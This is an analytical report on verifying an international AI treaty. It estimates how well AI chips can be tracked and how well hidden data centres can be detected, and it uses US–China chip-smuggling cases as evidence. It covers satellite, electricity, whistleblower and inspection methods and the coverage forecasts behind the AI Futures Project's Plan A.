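Even when records give a chip's location correctly, someone other than the owner may be using it under a lease. Chinese companies rent American AI chips in third countries, which US export rules allowed as of early 2026. Intermediaries can also obscure who owns the chips. C4ADS (2026), an investigation of diverted chips, describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. Bloomberg's reporting, summarised by Epoch AI, suggests that the company's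 Malaysian data centres contain tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported.

Estimates for China vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The ownership data show Chinese companies with just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but exclude smuggled chips, which have a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents. Customs and production data suggest that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's total at the time, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range spans 3 million H100-equivalents, about ten times the 303,000 chips that a treaty with 98.5% coverage would have missed.

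Chips that China designs and makes itself add to the uncertainty. Of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents in the ownership data, Chinese customers bought about 400,000 from Nvidia through official channels. Huawei made most of the rest, and Epoch AI relies on outside analysts' estimates of Huawei's output. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats open data on China's computing systems as a lower bound. Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4% of Nvidia's by computing power, so even a large error would barely change the global total. But it would matter much more to an American government judging whether China's declaration was complete.

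### Why new chips are easier to track

Tracking a chip from the factory avoids most of these problems, because few factories are involved. TSMC fabricates most advanced processors, using ASML's machines, and does nearly all of the packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory, a process called CoWoS. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory. Demand is also concentrated. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, by value, in 2025.

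Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that follows each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Because each chip model needs a fixed amount of memory, auditors could also compare the memory makers' deliveries with the number of chips leaving the packaging plant. To divert chips unnoticed, someone would then have to falsify the books of two companies, probably in two countries. For a chip from 2023, investigators must instead reconstruct a chain of server makers, distributors and owners.

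Chinese production would need its own inspectors, and a treaty could require any factory they can't monitor to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for leading AI chips would be too large and complex to hide today, and they expect this to remain true for some years.

### What growth does to a hidden stock

Tracking new chips would cover most of the stock surprisingly fast. Suppose that the computing power sold had always grown at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI finds for the period since 2024. For every 100 units of computing power that chipmakers sold in the past year, they sold 40 the year before, 16 the year before that, and so on, for a total of about 167. The past year's sales are therefore 60% of everything ever sold. In general:

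share sold in the past *t* years = 1 − 2.5^(−*t*)

According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so chips added that year made up 67% of the stock at the end of it. That is close to the 62% that 2.6-fold growth in a year would imply.

The table below starts from a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, of which one million are hidden, and assumes that every new chip is tracked.

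| Years of tracking | Share of all chips tracked from the factory | Share that is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 97% | 0.05% |

Governments could gain a lot by tracking chip production before a treaty is signed. If they began two years before signing, they would have factory records for 84% of the world's AI computing power on the day the treaty took effect. Reaching 98.5% through factory records alone would take more than four and a half years, so somebody would still have to look for the older chips. Coverage would also take longer to build if the stock of computing power grew more slowly. At 1.5-fold growth a year, the first year of tracking would cover only a third of the stock.

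The shrinking share of hidden chips would help Plan A, as long as the monitored projects could use the new chips. It would not help a halt on AI development, because the number of hidden chips is one million in every row. If the treaty also stopped chip production, the hidden share would stay at 2%, or rise if the parties destroyed some of the chips in custody.

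## How well undeclared data centres can be detected

Sales and production records can give a rough idea of how many chips are missing from a state's declaration, but rivals still have to find the buildings that house them. They can look from space or the air, search electricity and purchase records, listen to people who work inside and, if a treaty allows it, demand entry. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts such methods by how much they depend on the suspected state. Some need little or no access to its territory, some need its approval, and some need rules about the chips themselves.

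The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls large-scale AI development detectable because it takes so much physical equipment. That is true of the largest sites, but detection quickly gets harder as sites get smaller.

### Satellite and aerial images

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and much of the equipment that gets rid of the heat stands outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten explain how this can reveal a large data centre. Ten thousand H100s give off about 10 megawatts of heat, enough to need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet they fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Buildings that small rarely need so much cooling, so a row of cooling towers beside one is a strong hint that it houses a data centre. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with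 3% of smaller ones.

The cooling equipment of smaller data centres doesn't distinguish them from ordinary buildings. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like the ones on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Satellites can photograph a site without the consent of the state it is in. Epoch AI uses free, low-resolution images to work out when land was cleared and roofs were built. It then counts cooling units and fans in much sharper images to estimate the site's power. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, estimates based on cooling can be off by a factor of two. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applies satellite indicators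 to sites in Memphis and Ajman, and treats images as one tool among several.

Epoch AI often finds its sites through permits and news reports, so this work provides little evidence of how well satellites would find a site that nobody had heard of. The sites are also very large. The 96 data centres in an earlier version of its database averaged 157 megawatts of power for computing, or 15.1 gigawatts in total.

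Thermal images can add evidence that a site is operating. In December 2025, the British satellite company SatVu published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres (SatVu, 2025). Rockdale's best-known mine uses 700 megawatts, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, so we can't infer much from the image about 10-megawatt sites. We also can't tell from heat whether the machines inside are mining bitcoin or training AI.

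### What one small experiment found

In *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, Buskirk (2016) trained programs to recognise data centres from orbit. The most important result for treaty proposals comes from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025, a program that judges whether a site is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit for satellites on it. The classifier found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of those four was a small university cluster.

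Four misses are too few to establish a general limit. A classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The largest site the study's classifier missed had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, so it could start to fail anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can show that detection is possible at a given size, but not that it is impossible below that size. They also report how many data centres the classifier found but not how many other buildings it mistook for data centres, which would matter greatly in a search of a whole country.

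The limit is also measured in electrical power, but computing power is what matters for a treaty. Ten megawatts powers about 10,000 H100s. More efficient chips can do more computing with the same electricity, so a site just too small for satellites to recognise will become more dangerous with each generation of chips.

Aircraft and drones can photograph buildings from the side and show details of a few centimetres, which may help detect some sites of around 1,000 H100-equivalents. But they can photograph only the outside of a building, and they need access to the state's airspace, which a state operating a large secret site can refuse.

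### Electricity use and equipment purchases

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, while a busy data centre draws nearly the same amount around the clock. Utilities could search their records for large, flat loads. In a rival state, the utilities would have to cooperate, which in practice would require the government's consent.

A utility can easily see a flat load of 10 megawatts, but many of its other customers look similar. Koopmanschap and Barten mention smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses, as well as 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, hotels and cold-storage warehouses look similar too. At 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of comparable size.

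Purchases of cooling equipment, transformers and backup generators could provide another clue. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on LessWrong, suggests pooling procurement and other records, as banks and police do to catch money launderers ("AML" stands for anti-money laundering). According to the post, acquaintances of its author built a tool for searching Ukraine's public procurement website to estimate the country's computing capacity. This did not test whether purchase records can reveal a secret data centre.

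Purchase records and satellite images probably stop being useful below about the same size of data centre, because both depend on unusual cooling equipment. An unknown company's order for a large cooling plant might deserve a visit, but an order for ordinary air-conditioning units would not. A government can examine its own manufacturers' sales without asking the buyer's government. If the manufacturer and buyer are in the same country, other states would need that country's help or an intelligence source to learn of the sale.

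Two further signals, network traffic and physical emissions, are of limited use in a wide search. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network, so an outside observer sees only modest and irregular traffic. Sensors can pick up noise, vibration and electromagnetic emissions from a data centre, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they can help only to confirm an existing suspicion.

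### Informants and whistleblowers

Builders, technicians and researchers may know the purpose of a site that looks ordinary from outside, and they can reveal it. Intelligence officers can recruit them as informants, or they can come forward as whistleblowers without their government's consent, though the government can punish them. States could agree to protect whistleblowers and to let inspectors interview staff. Some proposals would also monitor where AI researchers work, since a secret project needs skilled people.

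Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, find whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but consider their effectiveness unclear. It depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If each person at a secret site had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report within a year would be 63% with 100 people and just under 10% with 10.

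The 1% figure is made up for illustration, and the assumption of independence probably makes the method look more effective than it is, because fear of punishment or belief in the project could keep everybody silent at once. Interviews have a similar weakness, since their reliability depends on how well people can lie. Baker and colleagues think better lie detectors might help, but warn that governments could abuse them.

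### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is the most direct way to settle whether a suspected building contains AI chips, because inspectors can go in and look. It also depends on consent more than any other method does. A state must agree to such inspections when it joins the treaty, and then let inspectors in when they arrive. Whether states would accept this is partly a political matter.

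A refusal would be some evidence that a state is hiding chips. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others can presume that a state that won't cooperate is breaking the rules. An AI treaty could also make refusal itself a violation. But a refusal wouldn't prove that the state is hiding chips, because the building might contain secrets unrelated to AI.

Six of the eight treaty and verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections. Inspectors must know which sites to visit, so the value of these inspections depends on the methods used to identify suspected sites.

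### How detection weakens as sites shrink

Koopmanschap and Barten rate the physical methods at four sizes, measured in H100-equivalents:

| Method | Is the site concealed? | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellite images | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aerial images | No | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
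| Aerial images | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Electricity use | No | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Electricity use | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Concealing a data centre raises the size below which each method stops being effective, roughly by a factor of ten or more. The ratings for concealed sites are judgements, though, and Koopmanschap and Barten say the range of what is possible is very uncertain. Smaller sites also yield less information from people and documents, because they employ fewer people and attract less attention.

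They conclude that inspectors using all the methods together could find most unconcealed sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. They can't rule out that a state trying to hide its sites could keep some of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents undetected, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

Scher and colleagues also expect small clusters to be hard to find, but they still propose trying to find every cluster above 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder at 625 times that threshold. Even so, Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it today.

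The two positions are easier to reconcile when we consider who is searching. Scher and colleagues propose that each country's law-enforcement agencies work alongside intelligence agencies, using mandatory reporting and records from the chip supply chain, so a government that wants to find a small cluster at one of its universities doesn't need a satellite. But a rival can't easily tell whether that government is searching honestly, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. For small clusters, the MIRI agreement therefore protects much better against negligence than against a government that cheats.

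Looser agreements would need less detection. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list cap any cluster's computing speed, at the equivalent of roughly 5,000 and 50,000 H100s. Only the second cap is above the size at which satellites work well for detecting unconcealed sites. An undetected cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI agreement's training limit in little more than a day, so detecting only clusters of that size or larger would do little to enforce a halt with a low limit. That could be enough for Plan A if the monitored projects keep advancing.

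### Why even a good detector raises many false alarms

Hidden AI data centres would be rare, and many other buildings could be mistaken for them. This creates a base-rate problem. If almost everything inspectors examine is innocent, even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than discoveries.

Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The figures for large sites are probably too low, because they miss Chinese facilities and data centres that companies run for themselves, and because developers have built many more since.

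Suppose that 10 of these data centres are secret AI sites. A detector flags 90% of the secret sites, but also 5% of the others. The share of alarms that are real is then:

real share = (hidden sites × 0.9) ÷ (hidden sites × 0.9 + other sites × 0.05)

| Sites to search | Secret sites found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 335 | 9 | 16 | 36% |
| 1,325 | 9 | 66 | 12% |
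| 10,000 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 30,000 | 9 | 1,500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 50,000 | 0.02% |

The last row represents a search among ordinary commercial buildings, which would be necessary if inspectors didn't already know which buildings were data centres. The detector finds nine of the ten secret sites in every row, but in the fourth row those nine are among roughly 1,500 alarms, so almost all the alarms are false. A team that inspected one building a day could check 75 alarms in two and a half months, but would need more than four years to check 1,500.

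In a search of 30,000 data centres, a detector would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.03% of the legitimate ones for half its alarms to be real. Nobody has shown that a detector can be this accurate for AI sites of 0.1 megawatts.

Declarations would shorten the list, since inspectors could remove every site they already monitor. But the MIRI agreement doesn't require states to declare data centres that have no AI chips, and these would still cause false alarms. According to a comment published with *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten's summary of their findings, monitoring becomes harder if a treaty allows data centres to keep running existing models. Inspectors then can't treat activity alone as a sign of cheating.

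### Combining independent methods

Several mediocre methods can work well together if they make different mistakes. A site that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of electricity, for example. Suppose that inspectors have three independent methods, each as good as the detector above, and use them to search for 10 secret sites among 30,000 data centres. The results depend on how many methods must flag a site before inspectors act:

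| Rule for raising an alarm | Secret sites found, on average | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A single method | 9 | 1,500 |
| Any of the three | 9.99 | 4,300 |
| At least two of the three | 9.7 | 217 |
| All three | 7.3 | 4 |

Requiring two methods to agree finds more secret sites than any single method does, and it cuts false alarms by 86%. Inspectors could also apply the methods in order of cost, starting with satellite images and sending people only to the sites that still look suspicious.

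But this calculation assumes that the methods' errors are unrelated, and they probably aren't. A small site needs less cooling, uses less electricity and employs fewer people, so every method is less likely to detect it. Concealment may also weaken several methods at once. If the methods tend to miss the same sites, combining them helps much less in finding those sites, though it can still help rule out false alarms.

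Baker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use attached devices that record network traffic or physical signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. They argue that each of the six could verify compliance by itself, with the others as backup. They consider satellite images and open sources less robust, so they treat these only as supplements.

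Some of the six layers are less useful than others for finding a hidden site. A device can monitor only the chips it is attached to, and inspectors can't attach one to a chip they haven't found. Until tracking covers nearly all chips, the search for undeclared sites will therefore rely heavily on people and intelligence agencies. The layers that draw on these sources need the least preparation, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The chip-based layers need more research, and states could probably get around them until that work is done.

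Baker and colleagues also limit their conclusions to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Such projects include a serious attempt to train a leading model at a single site, but not a cluster of 16 or even a few hundred H100s.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Ben Harack and colleagues are hopeful that states could verify agreements on AI, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. They propose finding hidden sites by combining satellite and aerial images, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers, and human intelligence and interviews. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that none of the eight proposals they compare, including this one, examines whether the methods still work when the sites are small.

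Spreading a hidden project across many sites gives inspectors more chances to find it. If a state hides 303,000 H100s at 30 sites of about 10,000 each, and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding any particular site, the chance that all 30 stay hidden is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Even weak detection could then expose the project, provided that the chances are independent and inspectors can act on a single discovery. Total secrecy is much more likely if one method of concealment works at every site.

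Intelligence agencies' detection capabilities are not public. The agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than open research suggests by combining satellites with intercepted messages and informants, and a government negotiating a treaty would know far more about this than outside researchers do. But using these discoveries in a dispute would be harder. An agency may refuse to reveal how it found a site, and Baker and colleagues warn that third parties would have trouble checking its claims. A challenge inspection could give third parties evidence they can see for themselves, if the accused state lets the inspectors in.

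## What chip smuggling shows about tracking

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them there. This is the closest thing to a field test of whether anyone can track AI chips while others try to hide them. The test is imperfect because export controls are meant to keep certain chips out of certain countries and don't require anyone to know where every chip is. But investigators have used sales records, customs data and site visits to look for missing chips, so we can see how well those methods worked.

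### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the interval, smugglers would have supplied more of China's AI computing power than legal imports and Chinese factories combined.

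Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 make specific allegations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled. Two cases account for almost 90% of these: 141,000 in servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro, and 111,000 apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so the true total could in principle be lower. Epoch AI thinks it is almost certainly higher, because the list leaves out undiscovered smuggling.

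To get from these cases to a total, Epoch AI makes two estimates and blends them. One follows chips out of legal supply chains:

smuggled total = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Epoch AI runs this calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, but a single calculation using middle values gives a similar answer. Counting three-quarters of the Super Micro servers, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting another 20% for inaccurate reporting leaves 153,000. If a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, the total is about 610,000, compared with Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this method.

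Nobody has measured what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its range is 10% to 80%, although a note in the same report puts the upper end at 60%. In the rough calculation above, a 10% detection rate gives a total of 1.5 million and 80% gives 190,000. That spread is close to Epoch AI's interval for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the guess about detection accounts for most of the uncertainty.

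The other estimate starts with the market inside China. It multiplies the number of vendors, which Epoch AI puts at 38 to 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. It adds an allowance for buyers who didn't use a middleman. The median is 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave one market and arrive in the other, so the similar results are mildly reassuring. But the estimates aren't fully independent, because both use some of the same press reports.

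### Why an earlier estimate was lower

In June 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips to China, and said the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. That looks far lower than 660,000, but it covers only 2024 and counts physical chips instead of computing power. Epoch AI's comparison allows for both differences:

| Median (90% interval) | CNAS, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
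|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

For 2024, Epoch AI's chip count is only about a quarter higher than CNAS's. The gap in computing power is wider because Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the chips were Hoppers, while CNAS assumed 67% and a larger share of older A100s. Most of the remaining difference comes from 2025, when smugglers moved more chips and about half were the much faster Blackwells. CNAS also published before some of the best evidence appeared, including the Super Micro indictment. Epoch AI borrowed part of its market model from CNAS, so their similar chip counts for 2024 are weaker confirmation than they seem.

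These numbers are large for a treaty. At the end of 2025, 98.5% coverage would have left 303,000 H100-equivalents outside custody, and smugglers had probably moved more than twice that many by then. The world added about 13.5 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so the median estimate for that year implies that 3.6% of new computing power was smuggled into China. The low end of the interval implies 1.4%, close to the 1.5% that the AI Futures Project expects Plan A to miss.

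### Who noticed, and when

Prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration by November 2026, according to a joint statement by the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party calls enforcement "largely reactive" because it often starts only after the chips have changed hands. The two largest cases support this.

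In March 2026, prosecutors charged a senior vice president of Super Micro and two associates, according to Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). The indictment alleges that they directed a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth ended up in China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, almost two and a half years before anyone was charged. One of the three, a contractor, has since pleaded guilty. The vice president has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is still at large.

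Inspectors checked the servers twice during that time. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, and a Commerce Department officer inspected in December. Prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived the inspectors both times and that the real servers were already in China. The MIRI agreement relies on a register of chips that inspectors can check. This case suggests that, besides counting machines, inspectors would have to confirm that each one is the machine in the register and that it works.

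The delay in inspecting the servers matters as much as the deception. Epoch AI notes that the $510 million in servers reached China in April and May 2025. At the average price in this case, they contained about 29,000 H100-equivalents. A single cluster of that size could repeat the Grok 4 training run in under seven months, about the time between the deliveries and the December inspection.

Megaspeed was under suspicion much earlier, but the investigation has still not established what happened to its chips. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed in June, the month Nvidia stopped selling to it. According to the Business Times' *Jensen Huang is gone. Nvidia's controls still need explaining*, journalists used trade records to work out that Megaspeed and its affiliates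 had imported about 136,000 Nvidia processors, roughly 50,000 of which were missing from the tally Nvidia gave the US government. Nvidia later said it had found more equipment in other warehouses, but did not say how much. Malaysian data show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 more processors in November 2025, five months after Nvidia put it on its "no sell" list.

The United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, as Revell (2026) reports in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. Ten days later, Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee that the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he also said that some of Nvidia's inspections had been blocked. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.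 The missing chips may be in a warehouse, but after two years neither Nvidia nor the US government has publicly accounted for what could be 111,000 H100-equivalents.

Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed shows that tracking chips across borders depends on sharing records. Singapore's police began the investigation in February 2025 and learned that the Americans were also investigating only on the day of the American visit in June, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police needed foreign records to learn whether they had stayed there. They asked Super Micro, one of the suppliers, and then the US authorities for help, but by November 2026 they had received little from either. If two friendly governments investigating the same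 company can't share records effectively, we shouldn't expect rivals to do so without binding rules on who must hand over what.

A smaller case involved a similar delay. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California computer company on charges of smuggling $300 million of servers in 2023 and 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The dates of charges can make detection look slower than it was, because prosecutors need time to build a case. Epoch AI points out that the Commerce Department had stopped Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the indictment became public. Still, a treaty partner would have to learn of a loss in time to respond, and in these cases most of the chips were already gone.

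In his Senate testimony, Nvidia's chief executive said that the smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer". Server makers can trace the chips further than Nvidia can, but the Super Micro indictment accuses a senior insider at a server maker. A register would therefore need records from at least two firms that have no reason to cover for each other.

Part of the failure comes from a lack of resources. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals, while the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had about $55 million a year for enforcement. A treaty body with a larger budget would presumably do better, but this record alone doesn't show how much better.

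### How changing rules alter what counts as diverted

Smuggling figures measure violations of American rules, which have changed several times. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the controls, was legal to sell to China until April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence. It lifted the restriction in July. Before April, Chinese companies had legally imported H20s with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, but an identical chip imported without a licence in May would count as smuggled.

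In January 2026 the United States reopened sales to China of a much stronger chip, the H200, which has the same maximum computing speed as the H100 but more memory. Officials now review licence applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American customers (Tang and Tran 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). Buyers must also identify their users and may not resell the chips or rent them out without permission. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s under this policy, which would provide more computing power than the median estimate for all the chips smuggled in by the end of 2025. China's government has approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the House committee cites reports that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading Chinese companies.

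Smuggling could therefore fall sharply without anyone getting better at tracking chips, because buyers have a legal alternative. The new licences also create another kind of diversion, in which a legally imported H200 goes to a user the licence doesn't cover. Tang and Tran expect this to be hard to audit inside China. The House committee quotes a letter saying that visits to check chipmaking machines there need the Chinese authorities' permission, can take weeks or months to arrange and take place under escort.

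Remote access complicates the definition further, because a Chinese company can use a chip that never enters China. The House committee cites a report that ByteDance was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through another company, which American rules didn't forbid at the time. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that is about 90,000 H100-equivalents, none of which appears in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Supporters of controls on remote access argue that such access undermines the restrictions on sales. Cloud companies already measure their customers' use and can cut them off, which makes rented chips easier to control than exported ones. But Tang and Tran warn that closer monitoring would affect the privacy of ordinary users, and that limits on renting could push buyers back towards smuggled hardware.

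The Commerce Department settled part of this debate with a rule in November 2026. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, 47 times the MIRI agreement's limit for an unmonitored cluster. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed, so a chip in Malaysia can become diverted without moving if its data centre takes on a new customer.

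This is closer to what the treaty proposals mean by custody, since it concerns what chips are doing as well as where they are. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on the parties, products, quantities and destinations. Those reports could become part of a chip register, but they record transactions rather than each chip's present location, and they don't cover chips sold before the rule. The proposed Chip Security Act would add security features to exported chips to make diversion easier to detect.

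### How a treaty would change the test

China has been an unusually safe destination for smugglers because selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal there. The Chinese government has had no legal reason to stop the trade and some reason to welcome it. The chips are also fairly easy to find. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers the sellers' figures unreliable. If the Chinese government wanted to locate these chips, it could start by demanding the sellers' customer lists.

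If China cooperated honestly, its declaration might well include most smuggled chips. Many are presumably in the data centres of companies that the government knows and regulates. In February 2026 an American official told Reuters that the banned Blackwells used by DeepSeek, reportedly several thousand, were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. If American officials outside China could judge where those chips probably were, Chinese officials should be able to find them with much less effort. The smuggling record is therefore too pessimistic a guide to what two willing governments could achieve.

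The smuggling record may be too optimistic a guide to what would happen if the United States or China cheated on a treaty. Journalists can find smugglers because smugglers need customers and have to advertise. A state that set chips aside for a secret project would have no customers, and it could order its own customs officers and companies to keep quiet. Epoch AI's market estimate would miss such a project completely, and the 25% guess about detection would be of little use because it draws on tax evaders and fraudulent companies. The record also covers only chips going into China, so it provides no evidence of how well China could detect chips that the American government was hiding, even though most of the world's AI chips belong to American companies.

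Smuggled chips would also be easy for a cheater to hold back, because the other side doesn't know how many there are. Epoch AI's interval includes both 500,000 and 1.5 million smuggled H100-equivalents. If China declared 500,000, American officials might not be able to tell whether the declaration was honest or left out a million.

The investigations could help check whether a declaration of smuggled chips is complete. Suppose American investigators had the serial numbers of 100,000 smuggled chips and kept the list secret. If China declared 500,000 smuggled chips, including 80,000 of those on the list, the declaration would seem to cover about 80% of the total, which would then be around 625,000. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and checking how many turn up in a later catch. The method works only if the listed chips are typical of the rest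 and China can't tell which ones are on the list. Prosecutions weaken the second condition, because an indictment makes public which shipments the investigators know about.

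## Model and expert estimates of achievable coverage

The sales records, detection tests and smuggling cases all come from a world without a treaty, so any estimate of the share of chips that a treaty could bring into custody is a forecast. The AI Futures Project has made the most specific forecast, 98.5%, and has also modelled what a government could do with the chips it hid.

### Where the 98.5% comes from

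Astral Codex Ten briefly defends the figure by arguing that giant data centres are hard to hide and that the rest can be traced through customer records. *Covert AI Projects*, a supplement that the AI Futures Project published with Plan A, makes the case at greater length by estimating how many chips China could keep out of custody if it cheated.

The estimate assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips one year before the deal, and that a competent US government carries out the policies Plan A recommends. The project estimates with 80% confidence that China could secretly have 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant computing power when the deal starts without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. In July 2026 the median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not accounting for the chance that someone would find the chips later.

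Coverage would therefore be 99.9% at the optimistic end of the interval and 98.6% at the pessimistic end. The 98.5% figure looks like the pessimistic end rounded down, which would fit Astral Codex Ten's description of it as a minimum. That minimum isn't guaranteed, because an 80% interval like the project's usually leaves about a 10% chance of a result beyond its pessimistic end, which here means coverage below 98.6%.

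That is also the chance only if both of the project's conditions hold, and one of them, American competence, is a big assumption. Smugglers had probably brought about 3% of the world's AI computing power into China by the end of 2025, twice the top of the interval. China might well declare many of those chips under a treaty, but the US government did not keep track of them. The words "unambiguous evidence" also matter, because the evidence about Megaspeed's missing chips is still ambiguous after two years of investigation. A treaty partner could face the same uncertainty for a long time.

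China's hidden chips are a larger share of its own computing power than of the world's. If China has a tenth of the world's AI computing power, the top of the project's interval, 1.4% of the world's total, is 14% of China's. Astral Codex Ten writes that the US could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit, but in this case the figure would be 86%.

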